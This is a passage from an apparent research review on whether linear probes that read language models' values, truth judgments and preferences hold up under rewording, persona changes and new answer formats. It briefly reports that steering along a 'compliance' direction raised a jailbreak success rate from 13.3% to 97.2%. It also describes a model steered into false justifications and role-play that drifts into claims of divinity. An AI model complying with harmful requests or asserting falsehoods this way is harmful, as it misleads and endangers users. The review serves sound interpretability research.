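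Even on Gemma, the direction isn't necessary for the model's choices. When Gilg and colleagues deleted it from the activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Oddly, deleting a random direction changed more choices.

Other directions also predict preferences. The researchers removed the probe direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times, so that each new probe was at right angles to all the earlier ones. On new tasks from familiar topics, the later probes did almost as well as the first, but on unfamiliar topics their accuracy fell sharply. The second probe followed preferences across personas nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. The third did poorly (about 0.16) on prompts that reversed the model's usual preferences.

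Several probes can score equally well on ordinary test data, yet only one of them may still work when the topic changes. The same might be true when the wording changes, so a claim of invariance needs more support than the usual accuracy score, which can't identify that probe in advance.

### No test of rewording

Gilg and colleagues never reword the tasks and compare the readouts, and they never test the probe under a new answer format. Their appendices contain only some related checks:

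| What they changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added "You are a helpful assistant" before the tasks | Utilities from choices | Correlation of 0.975 with the original utilities |
| Moved the evil persona prompt to an earlier message | Effect of steering on choices | Range of 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 |
| Renamed the options from A and B to 1 and 2 | Whether activations copied from another prompt reverse the choice | 75% reversed, compared with 84% without renaming |

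The last check comes closest to a change of answer format. The researchers showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied its activations at the end-of-turn token, and pasted them into the original prompt. This usually made Gemma switch to the other task, even after the labels had changed. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, only 31% of choices switched. So the token seems to carry signals for both the preferred position and the preferred task. But the researchers copied whole activation vectors and did not apply the probe, so this doesn't show that the probe's readout would stay the same.

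*Utility Engineering* has a similar gap. It reports that utilities calculated from GPT-4o's answers correlated highly across seven languages, several phrasings of the question and several kinds of option label, but it did not repeat these checks on its probes.

The persona and cheese experiments show that the probe is sensitive to changes in preference, but not that it is invariant to changes in wording. Suppose a probe correctly follows the model's preference, giving a task about cheese a readout of 1.5 after "You adore cheese" and −1.0 after "You hate cheese". If it then gives 0.4 after "Cheese is your favourite thing in the world", and the model chooses the task just as often as it did after "You adore cheese", the probe has failed a test of invariance. A correlation of 0.95 between changes in readout and changes in choice doesn't rule out this failure, because every prompt in that comparison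 was meant to change the preference.

The biography test has the same limitation. It showed that the readout for the relevant task changed more than the readouts for the 49 other tasks, but not that those other readouts stayed within a margin.

### Values with and without a prompt

A model can express a value because a prompt asks it to or because it tends to do so anyway. A probe trained in one of these conditions can work in the other only if the model represents the value similarly in both. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two conditions for each of Schwartz's ten values.

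The researchers collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and had the model answer each one twice, once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt saying that it prioritised a given value. They drew the prompts from 500 versions to avoid depending on one wording. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then averaged the activations over each answer and took the difference of means between the two groups, which produced an unprompted vector (which they call "intrinsic") and a prompted vector for each value.

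GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer supported or opposed the value, so these labels are closer to stance than to relevance. But the two groups of answers may also differ in topic. In one example, the answer that expresses achievement responds to a question about getting a higher salary, while the contrasting answer responds to someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by productivity. An unprompted vector built from many such answers could partly reflect what users asked about.

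The two vectors for a value overlap but clearly differ. Removing the prompted vector's component along the unprompted one shortened it by 32% to 73%. The shared part seems to carry much of the value's meaning. When Han and colleagues extracted the direction common to each pair, the ten directions formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with compatible values near each other and conflicting ones apart. The differences between the paired vectors did not form this circle.

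They also steered the model with each vector, both before and after subtracting its overlap with the other. The table gives the average change in value scores for Qwen2.5-7B across five languages.

| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (scored 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

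The researchers extracted both vectors only from English answers, and both work on the questionnaire and in free answers. With the overlap removed, the prompted vector keeps about 73% of its effect on the questionnaire but only half in free answers. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the English vectors often lowered the scores in other languages.

The prompted vector's extra strength on questionnaires may have little to do with values. The difference between the prompted and unprompted vectors points in a similar direction for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476. When Han and colleagues steered Llama along this common direction, using a system prompt with instructions to comply with harmful requests, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. The direction seems to represent compliance with instructions. A value probe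 trained on answers to "prioritise security" would probably measure both security and obedience, and its readout could change if the prompt were worded more like an order.

As with steering in general, success in both formats doesn't show that a readout would be the same in both.

### An axis of agreement

Lu and colleagues compared directions across answer formats by deriving one axis from support-or-oppose choices and another from ratings. In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the two axes' weights peaked at 0.761, in layer 28. All eight models they tested had a layer where the correlation was above 0.706. If the weights average about zero, a correlation of 0.761 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees between the axes.

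The comparison is useful because "A" always meant support and "B" always meant oppose, so an axis built from the choices alone might only distinguish the two letters. The ratings gave a similar axis, which makes this unlikely. But the researchers chose the layers partly because the two axes agreed well there. They also compared the axes rather than the readouts of individual statements, so it remains unclear whether a statement that scores high in one format also scores high in the other.

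Further experiments support the view that this axis tracks agreement in general. Steering along it changed which word the model picked from pairs like "correct" and "incorrect", but not from pairs like "apple" and "banana". It also changed how the model rated the sentiment of news headlines. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards a wrong answer on alphabetical order, it often generated false justifications, such as that "i" comes before "h". In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than it matched the truth.

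Gilg's probe may be similarly broad. It was trained only on preferences between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the readouts are normally distributed with equal variances, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

### Readouts that reverse during a conversation

The clearest warning about context comes from probes for factual truth and ethics, not for a model's values. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B yes-or-no questions together with an answer, and trained a logistic regression on the activations at "Yes" or "No" to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For each question, they subtracted the probe's readout for the incorrect answer from its readout for the correct one, then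 added up the differences to get a margin. If the correct answer has a readout of 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question contributes 3. A negative margin means the probe scores the incorrect answers higher overall.

They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After this instruction and two examples, the margin for new factual questions was negative. The same happened with an ethics probe, which is the closest to a value probe in these tests. In both cases, the probe may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true or ethical one but was the opposite under this instruction.

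So they added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the factual probe had to use a direction that worked with and without the instruction. The new probe still wasn't robust to other contexts. They replayed a conversation in which a chatbot comes to claim that it is conscious, and another in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative.

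The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, but on general facts only from 99% to 95%. The probe fails badly here if it is meant to detect truth, but it works if it is meant to detect what the model will currently assert. How to judge a value probe likewise depends on whether it is meant to measure lasting values or the preferences the model is acting on at the moment.

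Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains the reversals. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readouts flipped depending on which side was speaking. A science-fiction story with similar content, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request, had much less effect. The researchers used only a few conversations, and they note that asking the test question may itself change the role. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so good results on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

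### One shared representation, or one for each role

Some of this evidence suggests that a model has a single representation of value that all its personas use. Gilg's Assistant probe predicted the preferences of personas it had never seen, and its direction controlled their choices. The vectors from prompted and unprompted answers shared a component that matched the structure of human values. Lu's axis appeared in several tasks and two answer formats. If this reading is right, a value probe could in principle work across many contexts, because it would read the same representation in each.

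Other evidence suggests that the signal a probe reads belongs to the active persona. The Assistant's probe barely detected the fine-tuned sadist's preferences. Even among prompted personas, probes remained strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. In 30 pairings that left out the Assistant, the readouts correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations the probe was reading. Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of one underlying character behind all the personas. The probes leaned somewhat towards the Assistant's preferences, but slightly more towards the mathematician's.

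The two readings are partly compatible. Personas could share much of a scale from bad to good but differ in where each task falls on it. This would explain why one direction can steer all of Gemma's prompted personas and why its readouts change with the persona. But it would mean that a value probe measures what the current role favours, and that there may be no way to read the model's values independently of a role.

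Rewording is hard to test because it may also change the persona the model adopts. "Should a doctor tell a patient a painful truth?" and "You're a doctor. Do you tell your patient the painful truth?" look like paraphrases, but the second might make the model answer as a doctor. A change in the probe's readout could then be correct.

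## Tests that reword the text a probe reads

*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests probes for political opinions, which are close to values, on new texts and under several prompts. The researchers split the left-right divide into four dimensions: economic (equality or markets), diplomatic (the world or the nation), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition). GPT-4o wrote left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, and the researchers trained a separate probe for each dimension on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The labels record which side GPT-4o was told to write for, so the probes learn a text's position, which may differ from that of the probed model.

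On unseen statements from the same source, logistic regression averaged 92% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model, and the difference of means averaged 64% to 92%. Hu and colleagues then applied the frozen probes to statements based on 8values, an online political quiz, and on a bias questionnaire from the media site AllSides. On Llama3-8B the four probes stayed accurate, while a probe trained on a single left-right axis got worse. This is harder than a paraphrase test in one way, because the topics changed along with the wording. But accuracy only measures whether the readout falls on the correct side, so it can miss large changes in the readout. For example, a probe is still correct if rewording a statement lowers its readout from 3.0 to 0.5.

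The researchers also tested prompt framing by putting different text around unchanged economic statements. They added an instruction to guess the leaning, then the names of the two options, and then the closing words "The leaning is". From the middle layers onwards, the probes worked with all of these prompts, and the closing words helped most. Hu and colleagues suggest that the closing words give the model a clearer context. A simpler explanation is that these probes were trained using the same closing words, so this prompt most closely matched the training prompts.

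### Truth probes on damaged, reordered and translated text

Researchers have tested truth probes more rigorously than value probes, partly because it is easy to check whether a rewritten sentence about a capital city is still true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the statements in four datasets and measured how well probes on ten models could still separate true from false. The models came from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset contained simple statements about subjects like cities and animals. The other three paired exam or quiz questions with right and wrong answers.

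They made five kinds of change:

- one to five typos per statement
- stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters
- negation
- inverted word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which shows how badly the model predicts the text. For N tokens u₁ to u_N, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

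If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. If a typo lowers one of those probabilities to 1 in 1,000, the perplexity rises to about 32. For an OLMo model with public training data, versions of the text with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in that data (the correlation between perplexity and phrase counts was −0.69).

On the simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for all three methods: a linear probe, a small neural network, and the model's own probability of calling the statement correct. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, and the score based on the model's own probability fell fastest. The neural network's score also fell on the other three datasets, most steeply on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. It fell about as steeply on questions the model answered correctly, so a correct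 answer to the usual wording doesn't mean the probe will work on other wordings.

Haller and colleagues refitted the probes on each altered version, so the result is about the model's representations. But they chose the layer using the original text, and another layer might have kept more of the information.

They conclude that truth representations degrade in every model, but the evidence is uneven. For the two Gemma models, most of the slopes relating AUROC to perplexity are close to zero, and some are positive. The linear probe on Gemma-3-4B has a slope of exactly 0.00 on all four datasets, with no error. That probe may never have learned anything, since a score that stays at chance can't fall. Llama-3.1-70B has the steepest slopes, but it may not be the most fragile model. Although the slopes are called standardised, one is −5.30, and a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't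 go below −1. The spread of each model's perplexities must therefore affect its slope. Large models usually predict text better, so their perplexities may cover a narrower range, and the same drop in AUROC would then look steeper.

Some of the changes probably also altered the meaning. A typo in a date or a name can change the claim or make it unreadable, and machine translation makes mistakes. Translation lowered the AUROC a lot but barely raised perplexity, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the drop.

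These were all probes for correctness, but two MMLU topics come close to values. For Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was −0.44 for "moral disputes" and −1.29 for "moral scenarios", although the neural network started at almost the same AUROC on both (0.74 and 0.72). The "moral scenarios" items are more than twice as long as the "moral disputes" items, and the topics with the longest items, such as world history, had some of the steepest slopes. Value probes might be less sensitive to typos than truth probes, because a statement of values rarely depends on one name or number, but none of these studies tested that.

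### The dispute over negation

Haller and colleagues list negation among the changes that preserve meaning, but it turns a true statement into a false one. On Llama-3.1-8B, it had almost no effect on either probe trained on activations. But a refit probe can pass this test even if the model doesn't represent the truth of negated statements. For example, the activations might only encode whether two things go together, like Paris and France. Matching pairs are true in the original statements and false in the negated ones ("Paris is not in France"), so the refit probe could do just as well by reversing the sign of the original probe's weights.

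Researchers disagree about why frozen truth probes sometimes fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth probes don't generalise to such statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, read them as attributing the failure to the probing methods, and attribute it to the language models instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe made little difference with the more capable models.

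The standard for success was low, though. A probe succeeded on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5, which a random direction would achieve about half the time. If the topics were independent, a random direction would succeed on at least four of six topics 34% of the time, so the results for the middle-sized models are weak evidence. It would succeed on all six 1 time in 64.

Failure on all six is equally unlikely to be luck. The probes on Llama-2-7B may have been tracking the affirmative claim inside each negated sentence, which would make them rank false negated statements above true ones. An AUROC of 0.1 counts as a failure here, but it would mean that the information was present and the probe's ranking was reversed. Both Bao and colleagues' claim that weaker models lack one direction for affirmative and negated statements and Haller and colleagues' claim that the information survives negation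 could then be right.

A value probe that ignores "not" would also score "A doctor should not keep a painful truth from a patient" as the opposite of "A doctor should tell a patient a painful truth", though the two take nearly the same position. A test of rewording therefore needs some paraphrases that add a negation but keep the meaning, as well as statements that reverse the meaning.

### Two paraphrase tests with opposite results

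*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports that a probe direction almost stopped working when the questions were paraphrased. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probe direction kept most of its accuracy, but the two tests have little in common.

| | Zolfaghari | Cho and colleagues |
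|---|---|---|
| What the probe separates | Two fine-tuned copies of a model, one trained on correct answers and one on incorrect answers | Correct and incorrect answers, read by one model |
| Models in the paraphrase test | Five, with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters | Qwen2-7B |
| Activations | Average over all tokens | Last token |
| What changed | The wording of 106 questions, through synonyms, new sentence structure or translation into another language and back | A lead-in, such as "To be precise,", before an unchanged answer |
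| AUROC before | At least 0.9997, in cross-validation on the main question set | 0.998, on the training data |
| AUROC after | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.926 |
| Original wording of the same held-out items | No score given | No score given, but 0.91 to 0.94 in similar tests of this model |

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the surface wording of the questions, but some of the results are hard to explain that way. The probe did about equally badly on all three kinds of paraphrase, with AUROCs of 0.587, 0.593 and 0.579 on Llama-3.1-8B, although swapping a few synonyms changes a question much less than restructuring it. And on four of the five models, the same kind of probe scored above 0.99 on MMLU, where the questions were entirely different. A probe that depended on surface wording would probably have done badly on those questions too.

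The fine-tuning may have caused some or all of the drop. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell them apart almost perfectly. A probe can therefore reach 1.0 by detecting which copy produced the activations. Zolfaghari warns that the copies in the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings, because the original computing environment was lost. If so, the probe might have failed on those copies even with the original questions. Zolfaghari found that the direction separating the random copies was nearly at right angles to the honesty direction, but every pair of copies could differ in its own way that a probe can detect. Running the 106 original questions through the same copies would show how much of the drop came from paraphrasing.

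Cho and colleagues' test overstates how much the probe's score fell. They report a 7.2% drop, from 0.998 to 0.926, but 0.998 is the probe's score on its own training data. Probes on this model usually score between 0.91 and 0.94 on unseen questions in their original wording, so the lead-ins seem to have hardly lowered the score. The changes were also very mild. The words of the answer stayed the same, the probe read the last token, and one of the five "paraphrases" was the original answer.

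The researchers' second piece of evidence is that correctness accounted for 17 times as much variance as the choice of lead-in. They measured this in a subspace they had fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers, which would tend to raise the ratio.

Cho and colleagues' tests on other datasets were more demanding. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. The new datasets differed in content and layout as well as wording, so these results don't isolate the effect of rewording. But like Gilg and colleagues' results with several personas, they are a reason to try training value probes on several wordings.

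### Rewording the question but not the statement

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) kept each statement the same and reworded the question about it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B whether statements were true, with the answers "True" or "False", "Valid" or "Invalid", or "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe to predict each model's answer from its activations on the statement alone.

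On Llama, the choice of question made almost no difference at any layer. Gemma's results varied more, mostly in the early layers. At the middle layer, F1 scores for agreement between probe and model (maximum 1) were 0.93 to 0.94 on Llama and 0.90 to 0.92 on Gemma. The two models differ in size as well as family, so either could explain the difference in the early layers.

This test gives only limited evidence of invariance because the probe never sees the question. Its input is identical for all three wordings, and only the labels change. Similar scores show that the model's answers to each wording are about equally easy to predict from the statement, but not that the answers agree. If a model called a statement "True" but not "Valid", two separate probes could predict both answers correctly.

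The set-up could still be useful for values. A researcher could record a model's activations on "A doctor should tell a patient a painful truth", ask for its opinion in five different ways, and train a probe on each set of answers. If the five probes gave different readouts for the same activations, the difference would have to come from the labels.

### Building a paraphrase set for values

Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases, because it is hard to automate rewording that changes the text enough but keeps its meaning. This is probably even harder for values, since no fact determines whether two statements express the same position.

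A language model can write thousands of paraphrases cheaply, but it will tend to produce wording to which it assigns high probability. If the model being tested writes its own paraphrases, they may all be easy cases, given that truth probes did best on familiar text. It would be better to use a different model and have people edit the results, or to have people write the paraphrases from the start. Writers with different opinions would help, because supporters and opponents of a policy often describe it in different words. Recording each paraphrase's perplexity would show whether the set includes any unfamiliar wording.

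To check equivalence, raters could say whether a reasonable person might agree with one sentence and disagree with the other. This is a stricter test than asking whether the two mean roughly the same. In the doctor question, for example, an obvious paraphrase replaces "a painful truth" with "bad news". But bad news from a doctor is usually a diagnosis, while a painful truth might be that the doctor made a mistake. Someone could easily think that doctors must volunteer one but not the other.

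Loaded synonyms are a bigger danger, because they can introduce a different value. Saying that a doctor who stays silent is "sparing" the patient makes the silence sound kind, while saying the doctor is "hiding something" makes it sound dishonest. If a model's preferences depend on both kindness and honesty, its preference could really change with the wording, and a good probe's readout should change too.

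Differences in the reasons that statements give cause the same problem. One statement in Hu and colleagues' experiments says that taxes on the rich should rise "to provide for the poor". Another supports higher taxes on the wealthy and adds that they can narrow the income gap. A person who worries about poverty but not about inequality might accept only the first. A second group of raters could catch such differences if each rater saw only one version and listed the values it appeals to. Versions with different lists shouldn't count as paraphrases.

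Researchers need to record the model's own answers to each paraphrase, but shouldn't drop a paraphrase because it changes the answer. Doing so would remove the cases where the readout is most likely to change, making the probe look more stable than it is.

The set should also include near misses, which change the meaning with as few new words as possible. The table gives examples for the statement "A doctor should tell a patient a painful truth even if the patient has not asked."

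| Version | Type | What the readout should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Even if a patient has not asked, a doctor should tell them a painful truth." | Mild paraphrase | Stay within the margin |
| "Patients should hear painful truths from their doctors, whether or not they ask." | Stronger paraphrase | Stay within the margin |
| "A doctor should not keep a painful truth from a patient, even one who has not asked." | Paraphrase with negation | Stay within the margin, if raters accept it |
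| "A doctor should confront a patient with a painful truth even if the patient has not asked." | Loaded synonym | Follow the model's preference |
| "A doctor should tell a patient a painful truth only if the patient has asked." | Near miss | Follow the model's preference |

The wordings in a test are a sample of the many ways to express a position, so a few hand-picked ones can't support a general claim about rewording. Each held-out item also needs a score in its original wording, from the same model and probe.

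Near misses make it easier to judge whether a shift is large. Suppose the model agrees with the original statement and rejects the "only if" version. If the paraphrases shift the readout by 0.1 on average and the near miss shifts it by 1.5, the readout depends mostly on meaning. If both shift it by 0.8, the readout depends at least as much on wording as on meaning.

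## Experiments that change the answer format

Unlike a paraphrase, a new answer format changes the kind of reply the model prepares, such as a digit, a letter or a paragraph. The model prepares that reply in the same activations that a probe reads. *STONIC*, the benchmark by Chetvergov and colleagues, is a good starting point because it tests the same models on the same situations in several formats and records activations in each.

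### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situations

The benchmark has 5,144 situations from four datasets, including everyday dilemmas and dilemmas about AI. Each situation comes with two or five prewritten responses. In the rating format, the model gets one response at a time and picks one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the choice format, it gets two responses and picks the one closer to what it would do, with each pair shown in both orders. In the free format, it gets no responses and writes its own short answer. Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 configurations (models with fixed settings), of which 20 had chat training and 15 were base models.

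Ratings predicted choices moderately well. Only 17 configurations gave enough valid answers for this comparison. Fourteen of the 18 unusable configurations were base models, which often did not follow the required format. Ten of the 17 usable configurations passed every statistical check, and a typical configuration among those ten chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counting as half.

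The researchers also turned each model's answers into a profile of Schwartz's ten values. The median correlation between profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. No configuration met the researchers' own rule for how many answers the value scores had to cover. The correlations are also imprecise because each compares only ten values. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

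Part of the gap between free answers and the other two formats probably comes from the scoring, so the gap may overstate how differently models express values when they write freely. The rating and choice profiles both use the values that a scoring model assigned to the same ready-made responses, so its mistakes affect both profiles and can make them look more alike. For free answers, the scoring model had to read new text, and it found no values in 47% of the answers. Three people also annotated 200 free answers. The scorer's AUROC for detecting the values they found was only 0.585, although it was built for a different task, telling support from opposition.

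A model's answer to a single case can differ a lot between formats. In a case about a possible divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight comparisons. When it answered in its own words, it recommended seeing a divorce lawyer.

In a comparison that needed no scorer, the models later chose between their own free answers and the ready-made responses. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answers, with a median of 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the ready-made response) to +1 (always its own). The models' choices therefore fit their free answers in one sense, but a model might prefer its own answer for its style or detail rather than its values.

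### Activations before and after the answer

Chetvergov and colleagues stored the models' activations at the last token of the prompt and the average activations over the answer. They compressed each vector to 256 numbers, then trained a ridge probe for each format and tested it on unseen situations. They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. The table gives medians, and its first two columns of scores cover only models with chat training. The transfer columns show how much better the probe did on a new dataset than it would with shuffled labels, so zero means no transfer.

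| Format and measure | Before the answer | After the answer | Transfer, before | Transfer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (rank correlation) | 0.813 | 0.874 | +0.665 | +0.773 |
| Choice (balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5) | 0.725 | 0.772 | −0.079 | −0.121 |
| Free answer (rank correlation with value scores) | 0.248 | 0.314 | +0.170 | +0.263 |

The scores rise after the answer because a language model takes each token it produces back in as input. Once it has written "very much like me", the activations for those tokens encode the words, and a probe can recover the rating by recognising the phrase. Consistent with this, the best layer for ratings was usually near the end of the network before the answer and usually the first layer after it. Activations in the first layer mostly reflect the word they belong to. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat only the readings before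 the answer as possible evidence about how the model decides.

The probe with access to the answer scored 0.874, which may be close to the maximum. If a model mainly used two of the six phrases, equally often, a probe that always told them apart would score only about 0.87, because rank correlation also counts tiny differences in readout between responses with the same rating. The score of 0.813 before the answer could then be close to the maximum too.

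The probe for ratings transferred well to new datasets, even when applied before the answer. The probe for choices did worse than the shuffled-label baseline in all 22 usable configurations. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that models represent choices in a more dataset-specific way. But as with negated statements, a probe that does worse than chance may only have its sign reversed. When Cho and colleagues applied a correctness probe trained on TruthfulQA to HaluEval, which has a different structure, its AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47, but a refit probe reached 0.99.

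The labels may also have contributed to the failure. "Like me" means endorsement in every dataset, but the meaning of a choice label may differ between datasets. The activations after the answer contain the letter the model picked, so a probe trained to predict that letter should have been almost perfect. The score of 0.772 suggests that the labels instead recorded which response won, perhaps identified by its position in the dataset. If the first response is usually cautious in one dataset and bold in another, a probe trained on one dataset would tend to make reversed predictions on the other.

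Chetvergov and colleagues moved probes between datasets and between base and chat versions of a model, but never from one answer format to another. This direct test is still missing for values, but *STONIC* has the material for it. A researcher could train a probe on responses that the model rated one at a time, then apply it without retraining to prompts where the model chooses between two responses, reading at the last token of each response. If the probe measures what the model favours, the model should usually choose the response with the higher readout. Comparing readouts when the two responses swap places would show whether the second response's readout depends on the first.

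### A frozen probe in new answer formats

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind for three other judgments: whether a proposed answer is correct, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a response is safe. The main results on correctness come from four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then was shown both the question and its answer again and asked whether the answer was correct.

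The researchers trained a difference-of-means probe on prompts that asked for "Yes" or "No", using final-layer activations from just before the reply. They then applied it without retraining to prompts that asked for A or B, for the same letters with their meanings swapped, or for a full sentence. Its AUROC was on average within 0.009 of the AUROC of a probe refitted for each format. This is encouraging, although AUROC can't detect a shift that moves all the probe's readouts in a format equally.

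The frozen probe did much worse when the usual meaning of the reply was reversed. The table shows AUROCs for correctness. The "adjusted probe" column shows results after a correction explained below.

| Instruction | Frozen probe | Refit probe | Adjusted probe | Model's own reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question negated ("Is the proposed answer incorrect?") | 0.650 | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.665 |
| Reply "No" if correct | 0.640 | 0.805 | 0.781 | 0.617 |
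| Reply "False" if correct | 0.665 | 0.803 | 0.787 | 0.593 |
| Reply "0" if correct | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.769 |

With a negated question, the frozen probe's score fell to 0.504 for whether one statement follows from another and to 0.480 for safety, both no better than guessing.

A likely explanation is that the probe reads a mixture of the model's judgment and the word it is about to output. Suppose the readout adds two parts, one that is +1 if the model judges the answer correct and −1 if not, and one that is +1 if the model is about to output "Yes" and −1 if "No". With the ordinary question, correct answers get 2 and incorrect ones get −2. With "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the parts cancel and both get 0. Consistent with this, the probe lost accuracy on the models and datasets where the model followed the reversed instruction properly.

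Jang and colleagues corrected the probe by finding the directions that change with the instruction. For each item, they subtracted the activations under one instruction from those under another, so that whatever depended only on the item cancelled out. They then found the main directions along which these differences varied, typically eight of them. If E is a matrix with those directions as its columns, the adjusted probe is

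w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

which is the original direction with those components removed. In the toy example, only the judgment would remain, and the readouts would be +1 and −1 under either question. Finding the directions took no correctness labels, but it did take pairs of ordinary and negated questions from the other two tasks. A simple probe trained with labels in both the A/B and the swapped format did about as well as the adjusted one, so training on two formats may be enough.

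Reading at an earlier layer also made the scores more stable across formats. Halfway through the network, the frozen probe scored 0.786 with the ordinary question, 0.781 when "No" meant correct and 0.783 with the negated question. At 90% of the depth, the scores were 0.813, 0.648 and 0.632, in the same order. A researcher who picks the layer with the best score in a single format would probably choose a later layer.

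Fitting the probe more closely to one format made it less useful in others. Jang and colleagues also trained logistic regressions with weaker and weaker penalties on large weights. The probe that did best on "Yes" and "No" scored 0.84 there, but only 0.75 when B meant correct. A probe with a stronger penalty scored 0.83 and 0.81. As with Gilg's personas, the most accurate probe under the original conditions wasn't the one that transferred best.

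Values have no answer key, unlike correctness, so the most relevant test for them is one in which Jang and colleagues trained the probe on the model's own "Yes" and "No" replies. They then looked only at items where negating the question changed the model's judgment. On these items, the adjusted probe's readout still matched the original judgment, with an AUROC of 0.953. People hope for this result from a value probe, but it doesn't show that the original judgment is the model's real one and the other a mistake.

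A value probe could fail in the same way. If it was trained on prompts that ask "Do you agree?", it might partly detect that the model is about to say yes. Asking "Do you disagree?" about the doctor and the painful truth would then change the readout, even though the statement and the model's view of it are the same. Negating the statement itself, however, should change the readout. Questionnaires for people often include reversed questions to detect a habit of agreeing, and tests of value probes should too.

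These replies were all single tokens or short fixed sentences. The closest evidence on longer text comes from *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), which applied probes for factual uncertainty, trained on benchmark questions, to open-ended writing such as short biographies. The probes were competitive overall with ones trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies, but the results varied between models. Value probes may be harder to transfer to free text because opinions, unlike biographies, often can't be broken down into true or false claims.

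### Tracing a rating and a yes-or-no answer

A probe can show that a judgment is readable in two formats, but not whether the same parts of the network produce it in both. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how helpful a reply was and how positive a review was. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

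The researchers traced each judgment in four steps:

1. They paired items with opposite labels, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, in prompts of equal length. For each prompt they calculated the expected rating, which is the average of the ratings from 1 to 5 weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the expected rating is 4.4.
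2. They estimated how much each connection inside the network contributed to the difference in expected rating. The connections run between attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and MLPs, which process each token separately. The score for a connection is (S₁ − S₂)·∇R, where S₁ and S₂ are the sending part's outputs on the two prompts and ∇R is how strongly the expected rating depends on what the receiving part gets. If the output differs by 0.5 along one coordinate and the rating rises by 2 for each unit, the connection accounts for about 1 point.
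3. They kept the connections with the highest scores and checked that these were enough. Starting from the run on one item, they restored the activations from the other item along these connections only. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.
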